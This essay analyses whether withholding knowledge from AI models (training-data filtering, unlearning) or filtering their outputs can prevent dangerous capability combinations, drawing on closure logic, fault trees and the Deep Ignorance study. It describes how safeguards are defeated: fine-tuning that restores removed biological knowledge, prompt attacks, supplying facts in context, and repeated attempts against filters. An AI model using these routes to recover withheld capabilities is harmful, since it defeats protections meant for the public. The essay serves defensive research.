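# Preventing Dangerous Capability Combinations: Restricting What an AI Model Knows Compared with Filtering What It Says

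## The question and the two approaches

Some of an AI model's capabilities combine simpler pieces of knowledge and skill. A harmless example is working out whether a sailing boat can leave a shallow harbour at six in the evening. This requires the depth printed on the chart, the height of the tide at six, the depth of the keel below the waterline, and the knowledge that charts show the depth at roughly the lowest tide, so the height of the tide must be added. If the charted depth is 1.2 metres, the tide adds 1.5 metres and the keel extends 1.9 metres below the waterline, the boat clears the bottom by 0.8 metres. Each of these pieces is ordinary, but the question can't be answered if any one is missing.

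A *dangerous combination* is a harmful capability that needs several *building blocks* together. A building block is any concept, fact or skill, and some or all of the blocks may be harmless alone. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) points out that some harmful tasks break down into subtasks that each look benign, and that some biology laboratory protocols are used in both useful and harmful experiments. Both facts make it hard to decide which requests a model should refuse.

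A different kind of safeguard is to keep one of the building blocks away from the model. The claim under test is that the combination cannot occur if a needed building block is not accessible. A building block is *accessible* if the model can get it from any source when it acts, including its weights, its prompt, its tools or its own reasoning. For example, a model that never learned the depth of a particular keel can still answer the harbour question if the user types in the figure, if the model can look it up on the boatbuilder's website, or if it can work it out from a remark that an identical boat just touched bottom in 1.9 metres of water.

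*Advance restriction* means trying to keep the building blocks of dangerous capabilities out of a model before anyone uses it, chiefly by filtering its training data. *Post-hoc filtering* leaves the model's knowledge in place and blocks harmful requests or answers at the time of use. How much each approach can achieve depends on how models acquire their knowledge.

### How a language model acquires knowledge

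A language model is a *neural network*, a program made of many simple units in layers. Each connection between units has a number, called a *weight*, that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. In *pretraining*, the network predicts each next fragment of text in an enormous collection, and an algorithm adjusts the weights after each error to make later predictions slightly better. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe runs over billions or trillions of examples that take weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. They put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Pretraining produces a *base model*, which can continue almost any text plausibly and whose weights hold most of what the finished system will know about the world.

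A pretrained AI model stores what it learns in shared weights, so the developer has no separate entry to delete for each fact. What the model has learned about tides, for example, shares weights with what it has learned about the moon, harbours and subtraction. It is therefore easiest to leave something out before pretraining starts, but a mistake at that stage is expensive to correct.

*Post-training* turns the base model into a product. The developer may train it further on examples of good answers, or use reinforcement learning, in which an automatic score rewards some outputs and penalises others. *Fine-tuning* means any further training of an existing model, usually on far less data. Much of this work changes how the model responds, teaching it to answer questions instead of merely continuing them and to decline certain requests. But fine-tuning can also add knowledge. In the safety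 report, Bengio and colleagues give the example of a general model that a developer trains further on a large collection of radiological images. A developer who removes a subject from the pretraining data therefore has to check the post-training data for it too.

The finished model then becomes part of a system. Its *prompt* is all the text it is given when it produces an answer, including the user's question, any standing instructions from the developer and any attached documents. Its *tools* are functions it can call, such as a web search or a program that runs code, and their results go back into the prompt. Many recent models also write out intermediate steps before they answer. These steps matter for the claim under test because a model can use them to reach a conclusion that appears in neither its training data nor its prompt.

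*Position: The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) makes some of these routes explicit in its version of the claim, which is that a model cannot generate information absent from pretraining unless post-training teaches it or someone provides it as context. These exceptions cover fine-tuning and prompts, as well as tools if search results count as context, but they do not cover inference. In *Position: Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment*, Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) argue that a large model may be able to reconstruct removed knowledge from basic concepts that the developer left in. If so, a building block may be accessible even when it is absent from the training data, and the claim holds only in its wider form, which includes the model's own reasoning among the possible sources.

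### Where a developer can intervene

Siddiqui and colleagues distinguish two aims that developers tend to pursue together. *Alignment* means training a model to follow human intentions and values, which often depends on context: an explanation that is appropriate in a classroom may not be elsewhere. *Capability control* means setting hard limits that hold in every context, including when someone is trying to get around them. They draw the distinction partly because attackers exploit context, for instance by presenting a harmful request as an educational exercise. They argue that a few capabilities need a backstop because anything context-sensitive leaves room for such reframing. This is their answer to the possible objection that a perfectly aligned model would need no further limits.

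They find three places where a developer can impose such limits. The earliest is the training data, where the developer can filter a large collection after gathering it, build a smaller collection around the abilities the model should have, or have another model write synthetic text. The weakness of all these methods is that the developer has to find nearly all of the examples that produce a capability to remove it, and tracing a capability back to particular examples remains an open research problem.

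Developers can also intervene in the model's weights. They can train the model to refuse, train it against simulated attackers, or edit the parameters that seem to hold a given fact. These methods often work with an incomplete set of examples, which is an advantage over filtering. But many of them suppress a capability without removing it, so a model that has learned to refuse a question about keels may still have the answer in its weights.

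The last place to apply controls is the deployed system. Separate classifiers can screen requests and answers, monitors can inspect the model's intermediate reasoning, and access rules can block a model from using a sensitive tool. Siddiqui and colleagues observe that some system-level rules can give deterministic guarantees, for example that an agent never operates a bank account in response to untrusted text. Classifiers can't give such guarantees because they are probabilistic and sometimes err. System-level controls also run every time someone uses the model, which can slow down its answers.

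*Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, published in August 2026 by GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, divides the field a little differently. It covers misuse by non-state actors in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and sorts current practice into five safeguards on three levels. Pretraining data filtering and post-training techniques are on the model level, monitoring and access control are on the deployment level, and pre-deployment evaluations are on the governance level. Evaluations inform the decision whether to release a model and under what conditions, but do not restrict anything themselves. This scheme is useful for seeing what developers do in practice. For the question of missing building blocks, it is better to separate data from weights, as Siddiqui and colleagues do, because a model that never learned something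 may behave very differently under pressure from one that learned it and was then trained further.

Advance restriction belongs mostly at the data end of this line. It also includes a variant in which the developer trains the model on sensitive text, confines what it learns from that text to a marked part of the network, and deletes that part before release. Post-hoc filtering belongs at the system end. Refusal training is hard to place because it changes the weights but leaves the knowledge in the model. In that respect it is more like a filter than a gap in the training data.

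Each point also requires a different amount of effort. According to *Position*, changing pretraining requires access to the whole training pipeline and very large computing resources, changing post-training requires access to the weights, and making changes at the time of use requires comparatively little access or computing. The paper warns that censors could use safety methods for their own ends, but the same differences in effort apply to anyone who wants to undo a safeguard, and to the developer. A company can correct a faulty classifier without changing the model, but it may have to train again from the start if a capability survives data filtering. In the Singapore Consensus, Bengio and colleagues describe experiments with pretraining data as expensive, error-prone and slow to give feedback.

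### Why unlearning belongs to neither end

*Unlearning* is further training meant to remove knowledge from a finished model. The developer names a *forget domain*, the subject to weaken, and a *retain domain*, everything that should stay as it was. The training lowers performance on examples from the forget domain while holding it steady on the retain domain. In the harbour case, the forget domain might be tides, and the retain domain would include arithmetic and the rest of geography.

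Classifications of safeguards disagree about where unlearning belongs. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), which collects practices from the Forum's member companies, groups targeted unlearning with data filtering under "capability limitation", because both aim at a model that lacks the dangerous knowledge. It puts automatic detection of harmful use and control over who may use a model in two other families. The Singapore Consensus describes unlearning as active suppression and treats it as an alternative to curating the training data.

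Both classifications of unlearning are partly right. It has the same goal as advance restriction, and the developer can finish it before release, but like post-hoc filtering it starts with a model that has already learned the material and built other knowledge around it. Siddiqui and colleagues note that unlearning is generally presented as removing knowledge, but that newer evidence suggests it may leave latent traces from which the knowledge can return. Whether a method removed the knowledge or only hid it therefore has to be checked in each case, not assumed from the method's name. It makes sense to judge unlearning separately and not to treat its successes or failures as evidence about data filtering.

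### Three settings

A safeguard that works for a chatbot may do nothing for a model that outsiders run on their own computers. Three deployment settings cover most of the important differences.

| Setting | Where a missing building block could come from | What the developer controls after release |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted model without tools | The user's prompt and the model's own reasoning | The weights, and the screening of requests and answers |
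| Hosted agent with search and tools | The prompt, the model's reasoning, web pages, files and the output of programs | The weights, the screening, and the choice and limits of the tools |
| Open-weight model | The prompt, the model's reasoning, any tools the user attaches, and fine-tuning on any data the user has | Almost nothing |

A *hosted* model runs on computers that the developer or a business partner controls, and users reach it through an application or a programming interface. The host can watch for suspicious patterns, close accounts and fix the model for everyone at once. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a hosted model. Customers could add a missing building block this way, although the host can inspect the data they submit.

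An *agent* is a model that pursues a task over many steps and acts through tools. If an agent with web search lacks a plain fact in its weights, such as the depth of a keel, the gap may be only an inconvenience. The gap may matter more if the agent lacks a skill that takes long practice, or an idea it needs in order to know what to search for. The Singapore Consensus, by Bengio and colleagues, stresses that an agent's safety depends on the design of its prompts, tools and surroundings as well as on the model inside it.

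Anyone can download, run and alter the weights of an *open-weight* model. Users can easily switch off external filters, and the developer cannot recall the copies. According to the Singapore Consensus, open-weight models are about 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones on common benchmarks, so a capability that a company filters today may well be available for download within about a year. Theft of a closed model's weights would have much the same effect as a release, though the safety report notes that there was no confirmed public case of this as of December 2025. Siddiqui and colleagues regard control over the training data as the most robust defence for models in this setting, but they consider system-level control better for harmful output that arises from combining parts. On their account, an open-weight model that can combine what it has retained is therefore a hard case, because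 it needs the kind of control that its users can remove.

### Preventing, making less likely and making more expensive

The word "cannot" makes the claim strong, and people discussing safeguards often switch between it and two weaker claims. A safeguard *prevents* a combination in a given setting if nobody there can obtain it from the model by any means available to them. It makes the combination *less likely* if fewer attempts succeed, and *harder to obtain* if success takes more computation, data, money or skill.

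A filter with a low failure rate may fall well short of prevention. Suppose it stops 99 of every 100 attempts, and that attempts succeed or fail independently. Someone who makes 100 attempts has a chance of 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63 per cent, of getting through at least once. The filter may still be very useful, particularly if the host closes the account after the tenth attempt, but its value then depends on monitoring, which is absent once the weights are public.

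The natural measure for advance restriction is *recovery cost*, the computation, data or money needed to bring a restricted model back to the level of an unrestricted one. In the harbour case, recovery cost is close to zero if the model lacks only the depth of one keel, because the user can supply it in a single sentence of the prompt. It would presumably be higher for a model that had learned nothing about tides, because the user would have to supply a whole subject.

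Siddiqui and colleagues rely on this weaker kind of success when they answer the objection that removal is futile because knowledge in a large model is too diffuse and interconnected for anyone to take out a hazardous part without damaging general ability. They concede that perfect removal is difficult. But they argue that making *elicitation* (the use of prompting, tools or further training to bring out the most a model can do) harder is worthwhile in itself, because most realistic adversaries have limited resources. Their argument seems right, but it does not establish the stronger claim that a missing piece makes the combination impossible.

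Prevention is also the hardest of the three to demonstrate. A test can show that a capability is present, but a model's failure on the test doesn't prove that the capability is absent, because the tester may not have found the right prompt, tool or fine-tuning data. Siddiqui and colleagues list reliably certifying absence among the field's open problems. A failed attempt to elicit a capability therefore supports a claim of prevention only to the extent that the tester's methods and budget match those available to a determined user.

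## When removing a part prevents the whole

A missing building block rules out a combination only if the model can neither recover the block nor manage without it. Let K be the set of building blocks that a model has directly, from its weights, its prompt or its tools. The *closure* of K, written cl(K), is K plus everything the model can derive from it. A restriction prevents a dangerous combination T only if T lies outside cl(K). This is a stronger condition than a needed block being missing from K. In the harbour example, the depth of the keel can be missing from K and still lie in cl(K).

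*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) applies this old idea from logic to AI systems. It describes a system by rules of the form "all of these together yield that". To compute the closure, one applies every rule whose inputs are all present, adds the results, and repeats until nothing new appears. In Spera's example, a travel assistant starts with two capabilities, reading a traveller's request and retrieving the traveller's profile. Reading the request lets it search for flights and hotels and check visas. The searches and the profile together let it compare prices, which leads to bookings. After five rounds it has all twelve capabilities on Spera's list, including a discounted package that requires a flight booking, a hotel booking and an insurance quote. An inspector who checked only the starting set would find none of those three and wrongly conclude that the package was out of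 reach.

Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, state the same condition for facts in a language model. Suppose a developer wants a model to forget that Camila Flores has a child called Wyatt Ross. If the model still knows that her husband is Xavier Ross and that Wyatt's father is Xavier Ross, anyone who extracts those two facts can deduce that Wyatt is her child. Wu and colleagues call unlearning *deep* only if the target fact cannot be deduced from the facts that remain.

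K also depends on who is using the model. Spera shows that two sets of capabilities can each be safe while their union is unsafe. If T requires both u and v, a model with only u cannot reach T, and neither can a person with only v, but together they can once the person types v into the prompt. A developer who tests the model by itself is therefore testing a K that leaves out what the user supplies. The proof takes three elements and one rule, and the definitions are sound, but some of the paper's further theorems are doubtful. For instance, Spera claims that added capabilities bring diminishing gains, but in the three-element example the second capability brings a larger gain than the first because it also makes T reachable.

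Computing a closure requires a list of rules, and for any real subject the list will be incomplete. Missing rules make the computed closure too small, so T may seem out of reach when it is not. If the computation does reach T, adding the missing rules won't change that result, because adding a rule never shrinks the closure.

### Choosing what to remove

*Fault-tree analysis* is a well-developed method for working out which combinations of broken parts make a whole system fail. Engineers put the system's failure at the top of a diagram and trace it down to failures of single components. Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues set out the method for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in *Fault Tree Handbook* (1981), which NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) describes as the leading technical source on it.

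The diagram has two main kinds of junction. According to IEEE's *Fault Tree Analysis*, an OR gate means that any one of the failures below it is enough to cause the failure above it, and an AND gate means that all of them must occur. A *minimal cut set* is a set of component failures that is enough to cause the failure at the top, but would not be if any one were removed. A cut set with one member is a single point of failure.

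To apply this method to a dangerous combination, an analyst defines the top failure as "T is lost" and each component failure as "this building block is missing". A minimal cut set is then a set of removals that blocks T, but would not if any one were left out. The routes to T correspond to *minimal path sets*, which *BFL* (2022), a paper on a formal logic for fault trees, defines as minimal sets of components that keep the system running as long as they all work. An analyst who drew the tree from the attacker's side, with "T is achieved" at the top, would have to swap the two names.

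Suppose that a model can reach T only with {a, b, c}, {a, d} or {b, e, f}. No single removal blocks T. Removing a leaves {b, e, f}, and removing b leaves {a, d}. Every other piece occurs in only one route, so removing it leaves two routes open. Removing both a and b blocks all three routes, as does removing both b and d.

The original claim assumes that T has a "needed" building block, meaning one that every route to T contains. In this example, no block is in every route. The developer therefore has to remove a set of blocks, and any of six minimal sets would work.

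Now suppose that g and h, two pieces the developer left in, together yield a.

| Minimal cut set | Effect of the new rule |
|---|---|
| {a, b} | Fails: a returns, and {a, d} works |
| {a, e} | Fails for the same reason |
| {a, f} | Fails for the same reason |
| {b, d} | Still blocks T |
| {c, d, e} | Still blocks T |
| {c, d, f} | Still blocks T |

Removing b and d still works because nothing yields either of them and every route contains at least one. The developer could repair {a, b} by also removing g or h, but that means removing three pieces instead of two. Before the new rule was known, the routes gave no reason to prefer {b, d} to {a, b}. A piece is therefore a poor choice for removal if a model can easily work it out from others, as with a figure that anyone could calculate, even if it occurs in many routes. A measurement that nobody could guess is a better choice.

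Spera's framework also gives a quick check for each newly discovered rule. If any of the rule's inputs lies outside the closure, the closure stays the same. Otherwise the developer adds the rule's output and computes the closure again.

### Finding cuts in a language model

*Actual causality in fault trees* (2026) describes finding all of a system's minimal cut sets as a core problem of the field. Several existing approaches do this, starting from a complete fault tree. The designers of a power plant can draw that tree from their plans, but nobody has a comparable plan of what a language model knows.

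Wu and colleagues avoided this difficulty by using invented facts. They generated 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts about 100 fictitious people, wrote 48 rules of deduction, and fine-tuned four language models on the facts. For more than half of the facts, their search found between 6 and 17 different minimal removal sets. Blocking a single fact could require removing more than ten facts.

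They then tested four unlearning methods on 55 target facts, one at a time. On average, no method that removed at least 80 per cent of a minimal set also kept 80 per cent of the other facts; the best kept 77 per cent. One method could delete the target fact alone with little other damage, so the difficulty lay in removing the supporting facts. Even removing 80 per cent of a minimal set would not guarantee that the model can't deduce the target fact, because the remaining facts may be enough. The models had at most 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and the larger ones did better, so the exact figures may not carry over to newer systems.

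Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, present a method for choosing which facts to remove from a trained model so that it can no longer infer a target fact. They test it on the Harry Potter novels. A model that has forgotten that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings can still infer it if it knows that Arthur Weasley is the father of both. The method searches for such chains of facts by questioning the model and by decoding its internal activity for related names that its answers left out. It then discards chains that do not support the target fact. Finally, it weights each remaining fact by the model's confidence in it and selects for removal the set with the lowest total weight that breaks every chain.

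Wang and colleagues also replace the yes-or-no closure condition with a graded one, because a model's knowledge of a fact is usually partial. They count a chain as broken once the model's confidence in the chain's weakest fact falls to a chosen threshold. This makes the condition measurable, but it also makes prevention a matter of degree.

For each of two models, they picked 100 target facts and compared three choices of what to unlearn. The table gives their results for a training method that also rehearses facts the model should keep. In the chain columns, 0 means all the chains are intact and 1 means all are broken. The nearby-fact columns give the share of questions about neighbouring facts, outside the chains, on which the model's answer stayed the same.

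| What the training removes | Qwen3.5-27B: chains broken | Qwen3.5-27B: nearby facts | Gemma4-31B: chains broken | Gemma4-31B: nearby facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The target only | 0.56 | 0.95 | 0.39 | 0.93 |
| The target and all supporting facts found | 0.95 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| The target and the minimum cut | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.84 |

The cut is clearly the best compromise for Qwen in this table. Its advantage was smaller with the other four training methods on that model. With those methods, the cut preserved 75 to 78 per cent of nearby answers, compared with 65 to 74 per cent when the training removed every supporting fact.

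In theory, a cut breaks every chain, so the score of 0.58 on Gemma is well below what was expected. One likely reason is that training only weakens the chosen facts. Another is that the search missed some chains. It found 1,376 valid chains on Gemma, while the researchers' reference map, built from the novels, yielded 2,794. When they raised the number of targets on Qwen from 50 to 200, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.73, and they suggest that missed chains may partly explain the drop.

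Wang and colleagues weight each fact by the model's confidence in it, as a stand-in for how much its removal would matter, but a model may be more confident in trivial facts than in valuable ones. For a dangerous subject, a developer would want weights that reflect how much legitimate users rely on each fact.

### What one removal costs

The choice of pieces matters because removing a concept also blocks harmless tasks. Suppose a subject consists of 20 concepts and every task in it combines exactly three. There are 1,140 possible combinations (20 × 19 × 18 / 6), and each concept occurs in 171 of them (19 × 18 / 2), or 15 per cent. If only one combination is dangerous, removing one of its concepts blocks that combination and 170 harmless ones. Removing two concepts blocks 324 combinations, or 28 per cent.

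Post-hoc filtering can in principle block the one dangerous triple and leave the other 1,139 alone. But the filter has to recognise that triple every time, including when a user disguises it or spreads it over several requests. False alarms are a smaller problem. A filter that wrongly blocked 1 in 100 harmless triples would block about 11 of them, and it would have to block about 15 per cent of them to match the number lost by removing a part.

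Removing a concept is more worthwhile if many dangerous triples contain it. Suppose that 100 of the 171 triples containing one concept are dangerous. Removing that concept blocks all 100, along with the 71 harmless ones, and the developer does not need to list the dangerous triples or recognise them in use. Advance restriction is therefore most useful where dangerous tasks share a concept that harmless tasks seldom need.

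This arithmetic wrongly treats all triples as equally valuable and all concepts as equally common. Subtraction, for example, occurs in many more useful tasks than the draught of a particular boat. The count also ignores that there can be other ways to do a harmless task. Where there are, the real loss is smaller, just as a restriction on a dangerous task is weaker when there are other ways to do it.

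### Four ways the claim can fail

The closure condition implies four ways that removing pieces can fail to prevent T. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) touches on all four as limits of unlearning.

A model can regain a removed piece by inference, as when it derives a from g and h in the abstract example. It could also find a on a web page or get it from a user. Barez and colleagues warn that models may rebuild an unlearned capability by recombining harmless knowledge they retain.

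The model may also reach T by another route that the developer overlooked or chose to leave open. Barez and colleagues describe a case in which a model loses one method of reaching a harmful result and uses another. This overlaps with inference, because {g, h, d} is itself an overlooked route, but the two need different tests. Questions about a can reveal that a has returned, but a model that uses a route without a can fail all of them and still achieve T. A *proxy benchmark*, which tests harmless knowledge that tends to accompany a dangerous capability, could miss this failure.

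Someone can restore a removed part by fine-tuning the model. This changes K, so a removal that prevented the whole at release may not prevent it afterwards. Barez and colleagues cite several studies in which fine-tuning on a few examples restored unlearned knowledge. The closure condition does not measure how difficult it is to add the part by fine-tuning, which may be much harder if the model never learned the material.

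Removing a part may also prevent the whole when every part is too useful to remove. If the only route to T is {a, d}, where a is arithmetic and d is the ability to read a map, removing either would block T, but neither removal would be acceptable. The degree to which dangerous and useful capabilities rest on the same building blocks is called *entanglement*. Barez and colleagues consider it especially severe in cybersecurity and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear subjects, where the same information often serves both harmful and useful purposes.

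Whether the developer filtered the data or unlearned the subject later matters much only for retraining. With either method, a web search can supply a missing fact, an overlooked route stays open, and arithmetic is equally hard to give up.

### Listing what to keep

Instead of listing what to remove, a developer can list what to keep and exclude everything else. *Deep Forgetting & Unlearning for Safely-Scoped LLMs* (scasper, 2023), a post on the online forum LessWrong, calls removing named capabilities "active" scoping and restricting a model to its intended task "passive" scoping.

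A concept that nobody has noticed contributes to T stays in the model under a removal list, but a keep list excludes it unless the intended task requires it. A keep list also makes the closure much easier to check. A developer who removes two of the 20 concepts leaves 18, which form 153 pairs and 816 triples that might yield something unexpected. A developer who keeps only six has 15 pairs and 20 triples to examine.

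A keep list still does not guarantee that T lies outside the closure. Suppose a developer keeps a, c and e from the abstract example, which do not complete any of the three routes. If c and e together yield d, the model has {a, d} and can reach T. scasper similarly notes that models can probably learn harmful things from training text that looks benign. Neither list controls what a user puts in the prompt or what a search tool returns.

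The main objection to keep lists is how much they exclude. A list of six concepts leaves only 20 of the 1,140 triples, less than 2 per cent. That may be enough for a program that answers questions about tides, but scasper concedes that models trained on highly curated data might not be capable enough for many of the uses people want. Developers train general-purpose models on far more text than anyone could approve piece by piece, so a list of subjects to remove is usually the more practical starting point.

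## Filtering the training data

To keep a subject out of a model, a developer first has to find it in the training data. The data may contain hundreds of millions of documents, which is too many for people to read, and having a large language model read them all would be too expensive. A cheaper program has to sort them, and it will discard some harmless documents and keep some that the developer wanted to remove. Whether filtering works therefore depends partly on how much a model can learn from the documents the program fails to remove.

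In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested data filtering in unusual detail. They trained several language models from scratch on differently filtered versions of the same data. They aimed to filter out biological knowledge that tends to accompany the ability to cause harm but is fairly harmless in itself. They then looked for that knowledge in the models and tried to put it back.

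### From keywords to a classifier

The filter starts with a *blocklist* of technical terms. O'Brien and colleagues built it from scientific papers that the makers of WMDP-Bio, a public proxy benchmark, had collected as examples of the forget domain. They used a language model to search 15,231 of these papers, list terms that rarely occur outside scientific writing, and check each term again for relevance. They dropped terms that were too common in general biology papers, which left 6,178.

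A program then looks for these terms in every training document and keeps any document in which it finds fewer than two. In the harbour example, a blocklist for tides might include "neap" and "chart datum". Most web pages contain neither term, so the search clears most documents using very little compute. About 92 per cent of the documents for the main stage of training passed.

The blocklist flagged about 98 per cent of the labelled test documents in the forget domain, but only 44 to 58 per cent of the documents it flagged belonged there, depending on the test set. To keep the others in the training data, O'Brien and colleagues added a *classifier*, a small language model that estimates how likely a flagged document is to belong to the forget domain. They trained it on 198,184 examples. Nearly all of the expert-labelled examples were scientific papers, but the same knowledge can appear on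 the web in lecture transcripts, news articles or exam questions, so they had another model rewrite papers in these forms and added web pages labelled by a larger model.

The classifier removes a document if its estimated probability of belonging to the forget domain exceeds 0.0105, so even a 2 per cent chance is enough. O'Brien and colleagues chose to risk removing too much rather than too little. Building and running both stages of the filter added only 0.83 per cent to the computation needed to train a model.

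The classifier removed some documents by mistake, including a Wikipedia article on a college basketball tournament cut short by the pandemic, a news report on oil prices, and a programmer's question about protecting software from copying. O'Brien and colleagues think the rate of such false alarms is high. Labelling enough of the real training data to measure the filter's accuracy would have been too much work, so they judged the filter by what the finished models could do.

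### Matching the models

The models have 6.9 billion parameters and were trained on 550 billion *tokens*, pieces of text that are usually a word or part of a word. The first 500 billion came from English web pages. The last 50 billion, used in a final stage called *annealing*, included a larger share of scientific papers, encyclopedia articles and worked questions.

The "strong" filter uses only the blocklist and removes every document that contains two or more of its terms. It removed 8.42 per cent of the documents in the main stage and 9.36 per cent in annealing. The "weak" filter treats the main stage the same way but sends flagged annealing documents to the classifier, which removed 4.96 per cent.

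A filtered model could do worse on a biology test simply because it had trained on less text overall, or on less scientific text. O'Brien and colleagues addressed the first problem by repeating a little of the remaining data, so that every model trained on 550 billion tokens. Under the weak filter, they also replaced the removed annealing documents with others that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier had cleared, which kept the share of scientific text about the same.

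### What the filtered models no longer knew

WMDP-Bio consists of 1,273 multiple-choice questions with four answers each, so guessing scores 25 per cent. But always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent, a flaw that matters for any study that uses the benchmark. Three language models that saw only the answer choices scored between 50 and 55 per cent.

O'Brien and colleagues set aside the 405 questions that all three of those models had answered correctly without being given the question. Their own unfiltered model scored 73 per cent on these and 43 per cent on the remaining 868, so shortcuts had inflated its overall score of 53 per cent. They also ran a *cloze* version of the test with 1,076 questions. For each question, they gave the model the four answers separately, measured the probability it assigned to each as a continuation of the question, and counted the most probable one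 as its choice.

The table shows the results as percentages. The general average covers four tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading, including MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions on 57 subjects.

| Filter in the main stage and in annealing | Screened multiple choice | Cloze | MMLU | General average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.1 |
| Blocklist in both ("strong") | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
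| Blocklist, then blocklist and classifier ("weak") | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |
| Blocklist and classifier in both | 35.3 | 25.7 | 43.9 | 57.4 |

On the cloze questions, the filtered models did barely better than guessing. On the screened multiple-choice questions, they kept about half of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing. Some of that remaining lead may reflect real knowledge, and some may come from shortcuts that the screening missed. The differences between the filters are small enough that, with 868 questions, they could be due to chance.

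The filtered models might also have scored lower because the filter removed so many exam-style documents that they had too little practice with the format. To check, O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one on 98,764 multiple-choice exercises from other subjects. Both gained about two points, and the gap of about ten points between them remained, so lack of practice does not explain it.

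The weakly filtered model had a higher general average than the unfiltered one, but nearly all of the gain came from one reading test, LAMBADA, where it scored seven points higher. Training on the multiple-choice exercises changed LAMBADA scores by eight to ten points, so the test is evidently sensitive to small changes in training. On the other three tests, the two models scored within half a point of each other, which is better evidence than the average that the filter did little damage outside its subject.

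### Attempts to put the knowledge back

O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with *circuit breaking*, in which developers train small additions to a finished model. These additions stop text from the forget domain from producing its usual internal activity, while activity on other text stays about the same. Before any attack on the models, the two methods performed about equally well. Circuit breaking was slightly better at lowering the multiple-choice score, and filtering was slightly better at lowering the cloze score.

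Some attacks change only the prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues put 16 solved questions before each new question, the filtered models revealed less than the unfiltered model but more than the circuit-broken ones. Filtering did better on average than circuit breaking against text that an algorithm had optimised to draw out correct answers.

The difference was much larger when the attacker could change the weights, as anyone can with an open-weight model. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned each model for 10,000 steps on about 305 million tokens of papers from the forget domain. The benchmark's makers had drawn its questions from papers of this kind, so these were close to ideal training data for the test. The circuit-broken models returned to the unfiltered model's level after a small amount of this training, while the filtered models still had not reached that level by the end.

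EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post by the non-profit research group that led the work, calls a model tamper-resistant if its score stays below the unfiltered model's after the attack. A resistant model may therefore still have regained some of the knowledge. The post does not claim that filtering would withstand any amount of good data. All the models' scores rose during fine-tuning, and the filtered ones finished "noticeably worse" than the unfiltered baseline. Recovery was incomplete after 10,000 steps, but neither the post nor the text of the paper gives the size of the final gap.

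Ten thousand steps is not much training, either. The attack used about 0.06 per cent as many tokens as the original training and took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, or 34 chip-hours, compared with about 15,600 chip-hours to train one of the models from scratch. Recovery therefore required more than 34 chip-hours, which is a low minimum. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run a few hundred steps could run several thousand more for little extra money. They expect good training data to be the real obstacle, and point out that the WMDP datasets and tests reportedly cost over $200,000 to make. This would hinder an attacker less if much of the necessary text is already public, and the papers in this experiment came from an existing collection.

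The contrast was clearest when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia text, an attack that needs no specialist data. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores did not change. A user who adapts a circuit-broken model for an innocent purpose may therefore undo the safeguard by accident. A filtered model has much less hidden knowledge for unrelated training to release.

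### The open-book test

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a prompt can supply the knowledge that filtering removed. They had a language model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of papers in the forget domain. Each question had a closed-book version and an open-book version, which included the abstract in the prompt.

EleutherAI reports that the filtered model scored close to chance without a relevant passage in the prompt and close to the unfiltered model with one. It could still read a passage about the subject and pick out the answer. In the previous section's terms, filtering had removed facts from the model's starting set K, and the prompt put them back. The test was somewhat easy because the prompt always contained the right passage and nothing misleading, whereas the results of a real search would often be messier.

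Circuit breaking did better here because it interferes with how a model processes the subject, wherever the text comes from. The circuit-broken models often failed even when the prompt contained the answer. Because the two methods have complementary strengths, O'Brien and colleagues also applied circuit breaking to the filtered models. The combination withstood the solved-example prompts and direct manipulation of the model's internal activity better than filtering alone. It may also have made the models slightly more resistant to fine-tuning.

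None of the models withstood fine-tuning followed by an open-book test, probably because fine-tuning disables the circuit breaking and the passage provided in the test then supplies what filtering left out. This is a serious weakness for an open-weight model, because the same person can fine-tune it and give it the passage. O'Brien and colleagues argue that this attack may add little danger, since someone who can find the right passage could also read it without the model. Their argument is more convincing for a single fact than for a task that requires understanding and connecting many passages.

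A company that hosts a model could keep a sensitive subject out of the model's weights and put it in a database that the model can consult only for approved users. Researchers could then use the material without the company training a separate model for them.

### Teaching false facts instead

Wrong knowledge might be even harder to fix than missing knowledge, because an attacker would have to correct the errors as well as supply the truth. O'Brien and colleagues also tested this idea, using a language model to rewrite the papers on the forget domain in two ways. One version changed technical details so that a non-expert would not notice, and the other replaced the specialist content with muddled school biology. They then mixed these documents into the annealing data of filtered models.

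The false documents slowed the fine-tuning attack slightly on the multiple-choice test. On the other tests, they did not help and often raised the score. The higher scores are surprising, since false statements should not teach correct answers. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that biology-like text made the models better at exploiting shortcuts in the test. They also suspect that rewriting each paper separately produced unrelated errors, so the model had no consistent false account to learn. The result is evidence against this simple way of producing false documents, but a more careful set might do better.

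### Knowledge and habits

Filtering works better for some kinds of content than for others. Other researchers had removed toxic and generally harmful text from training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues tested two models with 1.7 billion parameters each, one trained on data filtered in this way and one on unfiltered data. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning and was much more vulnerable to prompts containing examples of harmful answers.

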